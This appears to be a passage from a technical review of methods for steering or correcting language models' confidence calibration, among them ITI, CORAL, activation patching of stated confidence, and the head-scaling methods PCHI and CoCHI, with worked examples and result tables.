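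The two papers' results can't be combined into one ranking because Miao and colleagues used few-shot prompts, an instruction-tuned Mistral and 25 bins for ECE, while Ren and colleagues used prompts without examples and an earlier Mistral without instruction tuning. Miao and colleagues didn't compare their method, CORAL, with temperature scaling, and Ren and colleagues' main results don't include ECE for the unedited models. Neither paper gives good evidence that steering toward truth improves calibration. The large increases in ECE are weak evidence that steering harms calibration, since a properly tuned edit might have avoided them.

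### What a constant shift can do to confidence

There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from ITI here. The method adds the same vector on every question. Suppose that the effect on confidence is equally uniform, and that the edit lowers the log-odds of every confidence $c$ by 1:

$$\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \ln\frac{c}{1-c} - 1.$$

A confidence of 0.90 has log-odds of 2.20. The edit lowers this to 1.20, which is a confidence of 0.77. If a right and a wrong answer both started at 0.90, both end at 0.77, so confidence still doesn't distinguish them.

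*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) assumes that each concept corresponds to a direction in the activations and that the concept's log-odds are a linear function of the activation. From this it derives that moving a distance $m$ along the direction adds $a\,m$ to the log-odds, where $a$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the input.

A uniform shift also keeps all answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC can't change. *proxymate* (2026) proves this for any strictly increasing adjustment. In an extreme case from *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), GPT-4o-mini reported 100% confidence in its label for every support ticket, though only 46% of the labels were right. A standard recalibration method changed every 100% to 48%. This removed most of the calibration error, but AUROC stayed at 0.5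 because all the tickets still had the same score.

A uniform shift can still lower ECE when a model is overconfident at every level of confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports large reductions from subtracting one fixed direction on all inputs. But a uniform shift requires the errors to be in the same direction at every level. The model from the first section gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. Lowering all log-odds by 1 turns 90% into 77% and 60% into 36%. The first group is now closer to its true accuracy, but the second is 24 points too low, and the ECE rises from 10 to about 16. No uniform shift lowers the ECE below 10. Multiplying the log-odds by 0.39 instead, which is temperature scaling for a two-way choice, reduces it to about 3.

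For questions with lettered answers, the uniform picture has a stranger consequence. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, steering with strength $\alpha$ multiplies the probability of each token $z$ by a factor that doesn't depend on the prompt:

$$p_\alpha(z \mid \text{prompt}) \propto p(z \mid \text{prompt})\; e^{\alpha M(z)}.$$

$M(z)$ measures how strongly the examples used to build the steering vector favour the token $z$. If the possible tokens are A, B, C and D, the edit gives each letter a fixed bonus or penalty. A bonus for B makes B more likely on every question, whether or not it is right. If the edit is strong enough, the model always picks the same letter and gets about a quarter of the questions right. Mistral's 32.9% on MedMCQA is not far above that, but we would need to count the letters it chose to show that this is what happened.

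Real models aren't this simple, because the layers after the edit are nonlinear. If $o(h)$ is the vector of output scores that the later layers compute from an activation $h$, then a small shift $v$ has roughly the effect

$$o(h+v) \approx o(h) + J(h)\,v.$$

The Jacobian matrix $J(h)$ contains the sensitivity of every output score to every number in the activation. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) states that it must be computed at each input's own activation. The same $v$ can therefore lower the confidence of one answer from 0.90 to 0.77 and leave another at 0.88. The approximation based on $J(h)$ becomes inaccurate for large shifts, because the model normalises its vectors before each step, so the effect on later layers levels off instead of growing in proportion to the steering strength.

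A constant edit can therefore improve or worsen discrimination in a real model, depending on whether the activations behind wrong answers are more sensitive to the shift than those behind right ones. Nothing in ITI's procedure selects for that. AUROC before and after the edit would show whether discrimination improved, but neither paper reports it.

### Correcting the probabilities with CORAL

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) states formally that a correction based only on the confidence score can't distinguish answers with the same score. Separating two answers that both score 0.90 requires other information about them, which CORAL gets from the residual stream.

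For a question with $n$ options, the method of Miao and colleagues works as follows:

1. Run the question through the model once with each option attached, and average one layer's activations over the tokens of the option.
2. Feed each average to a probe, a small network with four hidden layers. The probe predicts the error in the model's probability $p_j$ for that option: $r_j = 1-p_j$ if the option is right and $r_j = -p_j$ if it is wrong.
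3. Subtract the average prediction from all $n$ predictions, so that they sum to zero. Call the results $\tilde r_j$.
4. Add them to the model's probabilities, replace negative values with zero, and rescale so that the total is 1:

$$p'_j = \frac{\max(p_j + \gamma\,\tilde r_j,\ 0)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max(p_k + \gamma\,\tilde r_k,\ 0)}.$$

Suppose a model gives options A to D probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and the probe predicts errors of −0.30, 0.20, 0.02 and 0. Subtracting their average, −0.02, gives centred corrections of −0.28, 0.22, 0.04 and 0.02. With $\gamma = 1$, the new probabilities are 0.32, 0.47, 0.14 and 0.07, so the answer changes from A at 60% to B at 47%.

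CORAL uses a model's activations to correct its answer probabilities after the model has computed them. It never changes the activations, so it doesn't steer the forward pass, even though the paper calls it a steering method and describes $\gamma$ as the size of an activation shift. The conference slides describe it more clearly as an "additive correction to base probabilities", and the summary for general readers also describes CORAL as adjusting the answer probabilities. CORAL would not change the model's reply to the same question asked in ordinary conversation.

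Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and actual errors, plus a penalty on large predictions. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, the best possible prediction from an activation $h$ is

$$\hat r(h) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,r \mid h\,]}{1+\lambda},$$

where the numerator is the average error for that activation. When $\lambda$ is small, adding this to $p$ gives approximately the chance that the option is right given its activation, which is what a calibrated probability should be. The penalty makes the probe cautious, so it leaves $p$ mostly alone when the activation says little. This also explains why $\gamma = 1$ worked best among the values from 0.25 to 3, since the probe's output is already an estimate of the correction needed.

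The paper gets one detail wrong when it states that a perfectly calibrated model has an error of zero on every option, since only the average error has to be zero.

Miao and colleagues trained one probe on 8,400 MMLU questions. They trained another on 10,000 questions, half from RACE and half from CommonsenseQA, and applied it to the other four tests without further training. The table shows their results averaged over the three models.

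| Test | Accuracy, few-shot | Accuracy, CORAL | ECE, few-shot | ECE, CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.8% | 64.1% | 19.0 | 4.6 |
| RACE | 58.5% | 73.0% | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.3% | 77.2% | 14.3 | 9.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (transfer) | 60.1% | 70.6% | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| HellaSwag (transfer) | 78.4% | 81.9% | 30.3 | 8.3 |
| OpenBookQA (transfer) | 49.4% | 63.8% | 15.4 | 9.8 |
| Math-MC (transfer) | 47.2% | 49.1% | 12.8 | 4.3 |

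The headline accuracy gains, 10% on the first three tests and 14% on transfer, are relative, and amount to about 6 and 8 percentage points. The gain on the first three tests comes mostly from RACE, and without it the average gain is 1.6 points. The transfer results are more interesting, because a probe trained without any questions from ARC-Challenge or OpenBookQA raised accuracy on them by 10 and 14 points. Adjusting the temperature could not have done this, since it doesn't change which option ranks highest. The activations therefore contain information about which option is right that the output probabilities don't reflect.

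The case for CORAL as a calibration method is less complete. Miao and colleagues had thousands of labelled questions but didn't use them to fit a temperature for comparison. On HellaSwag, where the models' confidence was far too low, a single temperature might have removed much of the 30-point error. CCPS estimates the chance of a right answer from how easily small changes to the last layer's activations alter the output. It had a lower ECE than CORAL in two of the nine model-test combinations from the first three tests. It did much worse on transfer, with an ECE of 59 for DeepSeek on HellaSwag.

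How large the gains look also depends on the baseline. In their slides, Miao and colleagues give Mistral's baseline accuracy on Math-MC as 27.4%, which makes CORAL's 45.7% look like a gain of 18 points. In the paper, few-shot prompting reached 44.9%, so CORAL's gain over it is less than one point.

Linear probes did about as well as the four-layer network, and combining three to five layers was no better than using one. In DeepSeek, layers 17 to 21 of 30 gave the best results, while corrections based on the first few layers left accuracy lower than no correction. CORAL adds about 20 milliseconds per question, or 0.3%, according to the slides, and training took under five hours on one consumer graphics card.

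Miao and colleagues tried editing DeepSeek's activations during the forward pass, with almost no effect. They amplified the sparse-autoencoder features whose removal had most harmed accuracy or calibration. Amplifying the top 128 features lowered accuracy by 0.12 points and raised ECE by 0.14. CorrSteer, an existing method that steers with features correlated with right answers, changed ECE on MMLU from 22.12 to 22.01, while CORAL lowered it to 6.21 on the same model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because CORAL's probe uses the whole activation and the edits used a limited set of features. Nobody has yet taken the direction that a CORAL probe relies on, added it to the residual stream and measured how confidence changes.

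## Where a model computes the confidence it states

The calibration tests of ITI and CORAL measure confidence by the probabilities a model assigns to answer options, but most users see only the confidence it states in words. Steering that stated confidence requires knowing at which tokens and in which layers the model computes it. In 2026, researchers looked for these tokens and layers by changing activations and checking whether the stated confidence changed. Some of the models they tested have 24 to 31 billion parameters, more than most models in the steering literature.

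### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. A researcher first runs the model on a normal prompt (the clean run), then on a version with some information damaged or replaced (the corrupted run). In a third run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation, at one token and in one layer, with its value from the clean run. If the original behaviour returns, that activation carries information that matters for it. For a measure $M$, such as stated confidence,

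$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If stated confidence is 0.95 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.27 in the patched run, recovery is 0.22/0.90, or 24%. Teplica and colleagues used a form of patching in which they blanked out names and restored activations one location at a time.

Patching every location requires a separate run for each, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients and run the exact test only on the most promising locations. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes both approaches. It also credits patching with "definitive causal claims", which is too strong because the conclusion can change with the measure and the way the researcher corrupts the prompt (*Deneb-Vritra*, 2026). *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cautions that a patching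 result shows a contribution under one set-up and doesn't explain the whole computation.

Steering can also help test where a model computes the confidence it states. If adding a confidence direction at one token changes the stated confidence, some later computation responds to that token's activation. This doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction, so the better studies combine steering with other interventions.

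### Computed on request or stored after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) compares two accounts of how a model computes the confidence it states. On the just-in-time account, the model works out its confidence when it has to state it. On the cached account, the model evaluates its answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result in the activations at that point, and reads it out later.

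The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The prompt contained, in order, a question, the model's earlier answer, a newline, instructions to pick one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the text "Confidence:". A token can only attend to earlier tokens, so the activation at the newline can't depend on the request for a rating. If that activation already contains a confidence estimate, the model formed the estimate before being asked for it.

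| Test | Just-in-time account predicts | Cached account predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer at the newline | No effect | Confidence shifts | It shifted in both directions, most in layers 21–25 |
| Corrupt the answer, then restore the newline's activation | No recovery | Some recovery | 24.3% recovery at layer 25, against −1.4% at the next token |
| Replace the newline's activation with one from another question | General disruption only | Confidence moves toward the other question's rating | It did, most at layer 26 |
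| Stop the final colon attending to the question and answer | Large disruption | Little disruption | About 10% of ratings changed, the same as in a control |

Steering at the final colon also worked, but in later layers, 30 to 35 of the model's 62. This order is consistent with the model storing an estimate at the newline and then passing it to the colon.

The swap is the most convincing of these tests because it includes a control. Any activation from another question could disrupt the rating, so Kumaran and colleagues also swapped activations between questions with similar confidence. Swaps between high- and low-confidence questions moved the rating further than these did, and in the expected direction, so the newline carries information about confidence as well as the content of the answer.

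The last test rules out only one version of just-in-time computation, in which the model computes its confidence at the colon directly from the question and answer. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that it rules out just-in-time computation, but the prompt has more than a hundred tokens between the newline and the colon, all after the request has begun. The model could also use the answer to compute a confidence at those tokens. When they stopped all later tokens from attending to the answer, 70% of ratings changed. When they let only the newline attend to it, 40% still changed. The newline is clearly one important source, but much of the information seems to travel by other routes.

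A much shorter prompt allowed a more direct test of the route through the newline. Blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed about 20% of ratings, with the largest effect in layers 22 to 28. Blocking the colon's attention to the newline changed about 21%, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. With the long prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the newline had no more effect than the control, presumably because the tokens in between had already copied the information.

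Kumaran and colleagues describe the evaluation as happening automatically while the model generates its answer, but their experiments show only that it happens when the model reads its answer back. The model generated the answers in an earlier run with the confidence instructions at the start of the prompt, so the activations in that run would have been different.

The main patching and swap results also held in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. In Magistral, replacing the newline's activation with an average had no effect on the rating. Probes could also read confidence from the written reasoning, most easily at its last token, so the model probably had another copy of this information. Stated confidence may depend less on reasoning in other models. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports that in two vision-language models, blocking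 up to 75% of the reasoning tokens lowered stated confidence only modestly, and blocking all of them raised it again.

It is harder to establish what the newline stores. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, and the newline's activation explained another 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a richer evaluation of the answer. The result shows that stated confidence isn't just a readout of token probabilities, but the extra information need not be about correctness. Overall, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than the average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

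### Components that raise the stated number

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that make it confident in wrong answers. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second prompt that replaced the model's answer with the true one. They measured confidence as the average output score of the numbers 70 to 99 minus that of the numbers 0 to 30.

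They kept only the cases in which inserting the true answer sharply lowered this measure. Qwen has more than 500,000 connections between components, so they estimated each one's contribution instead of patching it:

$$\text{score} = \overline{g}\cdot(a_{\text{own}} - a_{\text{true}}).$$

Here $a_{\text{own}}$ and $a_{\text{true}}$ are the sending component's outputs for the two prompts. The vector $\overline{g}$ is the sensitivity of the confidence measure to the receiving component's input, averaged over five points between the prompts.

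In Qwen, the highest-scoring components were almost all feed-forward blocks in layers 24 to 35, the last third of the model. Replacing components one at a time had the largest effect at block 30. In Llama, the largest effects came from head 3 in layer 14, the feed-forward block in layer 27 and head 18 in layer 13. Several of Llama's earliest blocks also had high scores, but replacing any one of them had no effect, which shows why the estimates need checking. In each model, mostly the same components stood out across datasets.

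Zhao and colleagues then shifted the outputs of the top ten components at the last token before the number. The shift was a fraction of the average difference between the two prompts. The table compares the resulting ECE with that of Platt scaling, which leaves the model unchanged and fits a two-parameter curve to its stated confidence.

| Model and dataset | No edit | Ten components shifted | Platt scaling |
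|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA (facts about entities) | 0.568 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama, NQOpen (search queries) | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.103 | 0.016 |

These components clearly influence the stated number. The edit also works in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where it cut ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068. But Platt scaling did better in every row of the table, even though the table lists each edit at the strength that worked best on the test data.

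The strongest edits probably worsened discrimination. On PopQA, raising the edit strength for Llama from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score, which also depends on discrimination, from 0.146 to 0.161.

A control experiment on Qwen gives the best clue to what the components respond to. In one case, the model had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. Zhao and colleagues tried four kinds of replacement and averaged the change in the confidence measure across all such cases.

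| Replacement | Example | Change in confidence measure |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | −8.50 |
| True answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 |

Replacing the model's answer with a wrong one lowered confidence about as much as replacing it with the true answer, and the attribution method found mostly the same components in both cases. These components seem to respond to whether the answer is the one the model gave, and only a little to whether it is right.

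The selection of cases limits this conclusion, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately kept the wrong answers that the model preferred to the truth. In other cases, where inserting the true answer raised confidence, the top ten components were entirely different and included several attention heads. They use this difference to show that their original set is specific to overconfidence. The other set may be more interesting for calibration, since its components might respond to correctness, but Zhao and colleagues don't report the replacement test for it.

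Models also have higher confidence in an answer because the prompt presents it as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested six open-weight models and found up to 26% higher confidence when an answer appeared as the model's than when it appeared as the user's. The answer was identical in both cases, so the difference can't reflect knowledge about the question.

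### Confidence and commitment

Kumaran's follow-up study makes the broader claim that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer. Models in the study rated an answer and later chose whether to withdraw it. For Gemma 4 31B on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with four options each, stated confidence predicted withdrawals with an AUROC of 0.80 but correct answers with only 0.53. Token-probability confidence scored about 0.63 for withdrawals and 0.66 for correct answers.

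A signal that controls a decision will predict that decision better than it predicts the truth. To allow for this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token-probability confidence could explain. Across four models and two datasets, the remainder still predicted withdrawals (median AUROC 0.64) but not correct answers (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence has a separate commitment component.

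The same result could come from a poor estimate of correctness. Suppose that stated confidence is

$$c = t + e,$$

where $t$ is evidence about correctness and $e$ is error unrelated to it. If the model withdraws an answer whenever $c$ falls below some threshold, the error affects the decision too. Removing $t$ then leaves $e$, which predicts withdrawals but not right answers. Kumaran argues that mere noise would predict neither, but this is true only if the noise affects the report and not the decision. So the test can't distinguish a readiness to commit from a mistaken belief on which the model acts. Either way, the remainder doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers.

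Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations just after the answer, before the model had seen the option to withdraw. At layer 38, a probe predicted whether the model would later withdraw with an AUROC of 0.94, while the best probes for correctness reached about 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer, the withdrawal probe reached only 0.68. Kumaran takes this as a sign that the model forms the state that predicts withdrawal after committing to an answer. But the answer options come after the question in the prompt, so reading them could explain some of the increase.

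To test for a causal role, Kumaran built two steering directions from activations at the token after the answer. One was the difference between the average activations for the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest. The other used token-probability confidence instead. In layers 31 to 40, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

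The two directions therefore have a shared part and separate parts. If $w_V$ is the stated-confidence direction and $w_P$ the token-probability direction, both of length 1, then

$$w_{\text{shared}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_V + w_P), \qquad w_{V\text{ only}} = w_V - (w_V \cdot w_P)\,w_P.$$

If $w_P = (1, 0)$ and $w_V = (0.4, 0.92)$, their cosine similarity is 0.4. Removing the part of $w_V$ that lies along $w_P$ leaves $(0, 0.92)$, which is most of the original length. At a similarity of 0.8, only 0.6 of the length would remain. Gemma 3 27B had a similarity of about 0.8, and Kumaran didn't run this steering test on it because such a small remainder is hard to interpret.

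Kumaran added each separate part to Gemma 4's activation at the last token of the later prompt, where the model decides whether to keep or withdraw its answer. Pushing the part specific to stated confidence toward low confidence made the model withdraw answers more often. Pushing it toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already withdrew only about 15% of its answers. Adding the part specific to token probabilities also changed the decision.

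So information tied to stated confidence, and not to token probabilities, can influence whether the model withdraws an answer. The experiment doesn't show that the model normally gets this information from the token after the answer, because Kumaran took the directions from that token but applied them elsewhere. Editing the token after the answer and measuring how often the model withdraws its answer would test this.

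### What to edit, and what an edit can add

Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as a sophisticated evaluation of the answer, while Zhao and colleagues and the follow-up study find that it is only weakly related to correctness. Much of the difference may come from the questions. Gemma 3 27B used the same ten ratings in both Kumaran studies, but the AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones was 0.71 on trivia with free-form answers and 0.56 on SimpleQA with four options. An evaluation of how familiar or fitting an answer seems could work well on ordinary trivia and fail when the wrong options also look plausible.

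The studies' findings about where the computation happens are compatible. In Gemma 3 27B, editing the newline after the answer has the most effect in layers 21 to 26, before information passes from it to the final colon. Edits to the colon itself work from about layer 30. Zhao and colleagues' components act at the same kind of final position in much smaller models, mostly from the middle layers onward. PCHI, a method from *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026), edits attention heads at a third possible target, the tokens between the newline and the colon.

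A successful probe isn't enough to decide where to steer. Probes could read confidence from the token right after the newline, but steering there had no effect. The newline's activation predicted stated confidence best at layer 40, well after the layers where steering it worked best. By layer 40, later tokens had probably already received the information they use. These layer numbers won't carry over to models of other sizes.

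Editing only the tokens after an answer has the advantage that it can't change the answer, so any improvement in calibration must come from the confidence. But, as with ITI, a uniform shift in confidence leaves discrimination unchanged. Both Kumaran studies built their steering directions only from correctly answered questions, so the directions separate high confidence from low confidence among right answers, but weren't built to separate right answers from wrong ones.

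To improve discrimination, an edit would have to make the stated confidence use more of the model's information about whether its answer is correct. Gemma 4 has some unused information of this kind on SimpleQA, where its stated confidence scored 0.53 and its token probabilities scored 0.66. But the linear probe after the answer also reached only about 0.66, so even if the stated confidence used all the information available to the probe, many wrong answers would still get high confidence.

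## Scaling and masking heads to reduce overconfidence

ITI adds the same vector to a head's activation on every question, which does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Multiplying the activation by a number $g$ has a different effect. If $a_h$ is the activation of head $h$ and $Q_h$ converts it to the width of the residual stream, the stream now receives

$$Q_h\,(g\,a_h) = Q_h\,a_h + (g-1)\,Q_h\,a_h.$$

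The last term is the change, and it depends on what the head computes from the text, so the same $g$ can produce very different edits on two questions. Setting $g$ to 0 switches the head off, which researchers call masking. A value of 1 leaves it unchanged, and anything above 1 amplifies it. Scaling can only strengthen or weaken what a head already contributes, whereas ITI can shift its activations in any direction.

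Two methods from 2026 scale attention heads to reduce overconfidence. PCHI rescales heads only when a probe detects signs of an error, and CoCHI switches off the same few heads for every question. In this section, ECE is in percentage points.

### Rescaling heads when a probe detects an error

PCHI, short for probe-conditioned head intervention, comes from *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*. Its researchers had Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Gemma3-4B solve mathematics problems and reply in a fixed format, with brief reasoning, an answer, and a "yes" or "no" to whether the model was confident. The same six tokens always come between the answer and the "yes" or "no". PCHI edits activations only at these tokens, so it can change the stated confidence but not the answer. It works as follows:

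1. For each of the six tokens, train a linear probe on the residual stream after a middle layer (layer 18 in Qwen). The training examples are answers that the model marked "yes", and the probe estimates the probability $p$ that such an answer is wrong.
2. When the model reaches one of these tokens, compute $p$. Set the strength $s$ to $p$ if $p$ is at least 0.5, and to 0 otherwise.
3. Rescale the heads in the next four layers:

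$$a'_h = \bigl(1 + (g_h - 1)\,s\bigr)\,a_h.$$

Each head has its own learned coefficient $g_h$, for a total of 128 coefficients in Qwen and 32 in Gemma. For a head with $g_h = 0.2$, if the probe gives $p = 0.9$, PCHI multiplies the head's activation by $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$. At $p = 0.5$ the factor is 0.6. At $p = 0.4$, which is below the threshold, PCHI leaves the activation unchanged.

The probe reads layer 18, and PCHI edits only later layers, so the edit can't change the probe's input. This holds even when PCHI acts on several tokens in a row, because a token's activation at layer 18 depends only on what earlier tokens computed in lower layers.

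To learn the coefficients, the researchers measured the gap $\Delta$ between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no". A positive gap means "yes". With $\Delta'$ for the gap after the edit, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\overline{\max(0,\ \Delta' - m)}}_{\text{confident errors}} + \underbrace{\overline{\max(0,\ \rho\,\Delta - \Delta')}}_{\text{confident right answers}} + \lambda \sum_h |g_h - 1|,$$

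where the bars are averages over the two groups. The first term pushes the gap for confident errors below a target $m$. The second lets the gap for right answers shrink to a fraction $\rho = 0.7$ of its original size without penalty. If the gap was 5, it can fall to 3.5 for free, and a fall to 3 costs 0.5. The last term keeps a coefficient near 1 unless changing it helps. Training leaves the language model and the probes as they are, and it uses $p$ itself as the strength, without the threshold.

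The learned edits affect many heads. For the last of the six tokens, 35 of Qwen's 128 coefficients ended up more than 0.5 away from 1.

### What PCHI corrects

The researchers trained the probes on 5,000 problems and tested the method on another 5,000. In the table, "last token" means the token just before the "yes" or "no". The two right-hand columns show how many confident errors and confident correct answers changed from "yes" to "no".

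| Model and edit | ECE | AUROC | Errors changed | Right answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no edit | 21.9 | 0.665 | – | – |
| with an added vector | 21.9 | 0.667 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| with PCHI, last token | 11.7 | 0.903 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| with PCHI, five earlier tokens | 9.2 | 0.911 | 63.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemma3-4B, no edit | 26.3 | 0.768 | – | – |
| with an added vector | 26.2 | 0.768 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
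| with PCHI, last token | 16.9 | 0.817 | 52.5% | 11.6% |
| with PCHI, five earlier tokens | 23.6 | 0.821 | 9.5% | 0.7% |

The rise in AUROC is the most important result. Qwen originally marked 97.5% of its answers "yes", which gave a user almost no help in finding the wrong ones, and temperature scaling couldn't have changed that.

Suppose Qwen marks 100 answers "yes" and 77 of them are right, which roughly fits its ECE before the edit. Applying the edit at the last token changes 19 of the 23 errors to "no", along with 8 of the right answers, so 94% of the remaining 73 "yes" answers are right. Applying it at the five earlier tokens changes 15 errors and 4 right answers to "no", so 90% of the remaining "yes" answers are right. Moving the edit to the last token therefore removes about four more errors but also about four more right answers.

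The ECE figures are less impressive. A system that assigned 77% confidence to all 100 answers would have almost no calibration error, while PCHI still has 9 to 12 points. Fitting a standard correction such as Platt scaling to PCHI's output would probably remove much of the remaining error, but the paper tests neither temperature scaling nor Platt scaling.

It is also unclear how much the rescaling contributes beyond the probe. PCHI does nothing below the probe's threshold, so the probe must have flagged every answer that changed. On Qwen's last token, it therefore flagged at least 82.2% of the confident errors and at least 10.8% of the confident right answers. A program could instead answer "no" whenever the probe's $p$ reached 0.5, without rescaling any heads. This rule would catch at least as many errors as PCHI. It might also reject more right answers, since PCHI's learned coefficients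 could leave some of the flagged ones unchanged, and only a direct comparison would show whether they do.

The added-vector baseline is too weak to show that scaling works better than addition. The vector is the average activation for wrong answers that the model marked "no", minus the average for confident errors. Qwen almost never answered "no", so the first average comes from few examples. The researchers added the vector at one layer, for every answer, at strengths from 1 to 8. Even the best strength changed almost nothing, so the shifts were probably too small. PCHI also had trained coefficients and a gate that controls when the edit is applied. A fairer test would train a vector with the same loss and use the same gate.

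The effect of PCHI depends heavily on which token it edits. In Qwen, editing only the first or second of the six tokens changed at most 0.2% of confident errors, while editing only the fifth changed 80.1%. The third token is "_conf", a fragment of the field's name, where the probe separated right from wrong answers less well. Editing it changed no errors to "no", but AUROC dropped from 0.665 to 0.382 because the probability of "yes" had become higher on wrong answers than on right ones. Counting "yes" and "no" answers would not have shown this change.

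PCHI became effective at the first two tokens when the researchers also stopped the six tokens from attending to the reasoning and the answer in the layers after the probe. It then corrected 70.2% of confident errors when applied at the first token and 80.6% at the second. Blocking attention alone corrected only 1.0%. Later tokens can normally attend to the answer again, which may undo an early edit. This would fit Kumaran and colleagues' finding that information about confidence reaches the output by several routes.

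Gemma was harder to correct. Acting on the five earlier tokens changed 9.5% of its confident errors, but this rose to 40.4% when those tokens could attend to the answer but not to the problem or the reasoning. Gemma's probes separated right from wrong answers less well than Qwen's, and PCHI had only a quarter as many heads to rescale in Gemma. All these results come from one random seed, one kind of problem and models of about 4 billion parameters.

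### Learning which heads a task needs

CoCHI has no probe to tell it when to act, so everything depends on choosing the right heads in advance. It makes this choice with causal head gating, a method that Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, developed to find out what each head contributes to a task. The method multiplies every head's activation by a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1 and learns all the gates together, leaving the model's weights alone. In the form that CoCHI uses, the objective is

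$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\overline{\ln P(y \mid x;\, G)}\; -\; \lambda\,\overline{z}, \qquad G_h = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_h}}.$$

The first term is the negative log-likelihood of the target answer $y$, averaged over the examples. The second is the average of the numbers $z_h$ that set the gates, with each limited to between −4 and 4. A positive $\lambda$ rewards open gates, and a negative one rewards closed gates.

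A single fit would be hard to interpret, because a gate might stay open whether the task needs the head or the head makes no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$, then continue fitting from that result twice, once with a positive $\lambda$ and once with a negative $\lambda$.

| Gate when the fit rewards open gates | Gate when it rewards closed gates | Role of the head |
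|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Facilitating: the task needs it |
| Closed | Closed | Interfering: it makes the task harder |
| Open | Closed | Irrelevant: it makes little difference |

Nam and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with tasks in mathematics, syntax and common sense. Switching heads on and off confirmed their roles, since the right answer became less likely without facilitating heads and more likely without interfering ones.

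But a head's role varied a lot between random seeds. Across the tasks, 84% of heads counted as facilitating or interfering in at least one of ten runs. On syntax, at most 1.5% of any model's heads were facilitating in all ten, compared with 18% to 38% on mathematics. Consistently interfering heads never exceeded 1.3%. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads, any of which is enough for the task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. Different runs may therefore find different sets.

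### Switching off the same heads for every question

In CoCHI (class-oriented causal head intervention), Ren and colleagues apply this method to confidence on multiple-choice questions. The procedure is:

1. Sort the model's answers into four classes: right or wrong, with a confidence of at least 50% or below it.
2. Take up to ten questions from each class and fit the gates separately for each class. The target is the model's own answer, so for confident errors the gates show which heads the model needs to repeat its mistake.
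3. List as candidates all heads that facilitate confident errors, together with all heads that don't facilitate confident right answers.
4. Rank the candidates by the larger of their two gate values, and switch off the top $k$ for every question.

Ren and colleagues recommend switching off six to eight heads, but their appendix lists eight for Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B and ten for LLaMA-3.1-8B. They chose the number of heads, $k$, from 1 to 20 based on ECE.

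Parts of this design are hard to justify. A head that the model needs for confident errors may be just as necessary for confident right answers, because the model has to read the question and produce a letter in both cases. CoCHI could exclude such heads by requiring candidates to meet both conditions in step 3, but it accepts heads that meet either one. Step 4 ranks heads with open gates higher, so a head whose gates close in both fits, which is the sign of real interference, comes last. Ten questions per class are also very few for choosing among LLaMA-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads. Roles varied so much in Nam and colleagues' experiments that another sample of questions could easily lead to different heads.

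CoCHI nevertheless had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in every comparison in this table. The ± figures show the spread between runs.

| Test | LLaMA, temperature scaling | LLaMA, CoCHI | Gemma, temperature scaling | Gemma, CoCHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5.7 ± 0.4 | 4.9 ± 0.9 | 6.6 ± 1.7 | 6.0 ± 0.1 |
| MedMCQA | 5.6 ± 1.2 | 3.7 ± 0.9 | 5.6 ± 2.6 | 3.8 ± 2.6 |
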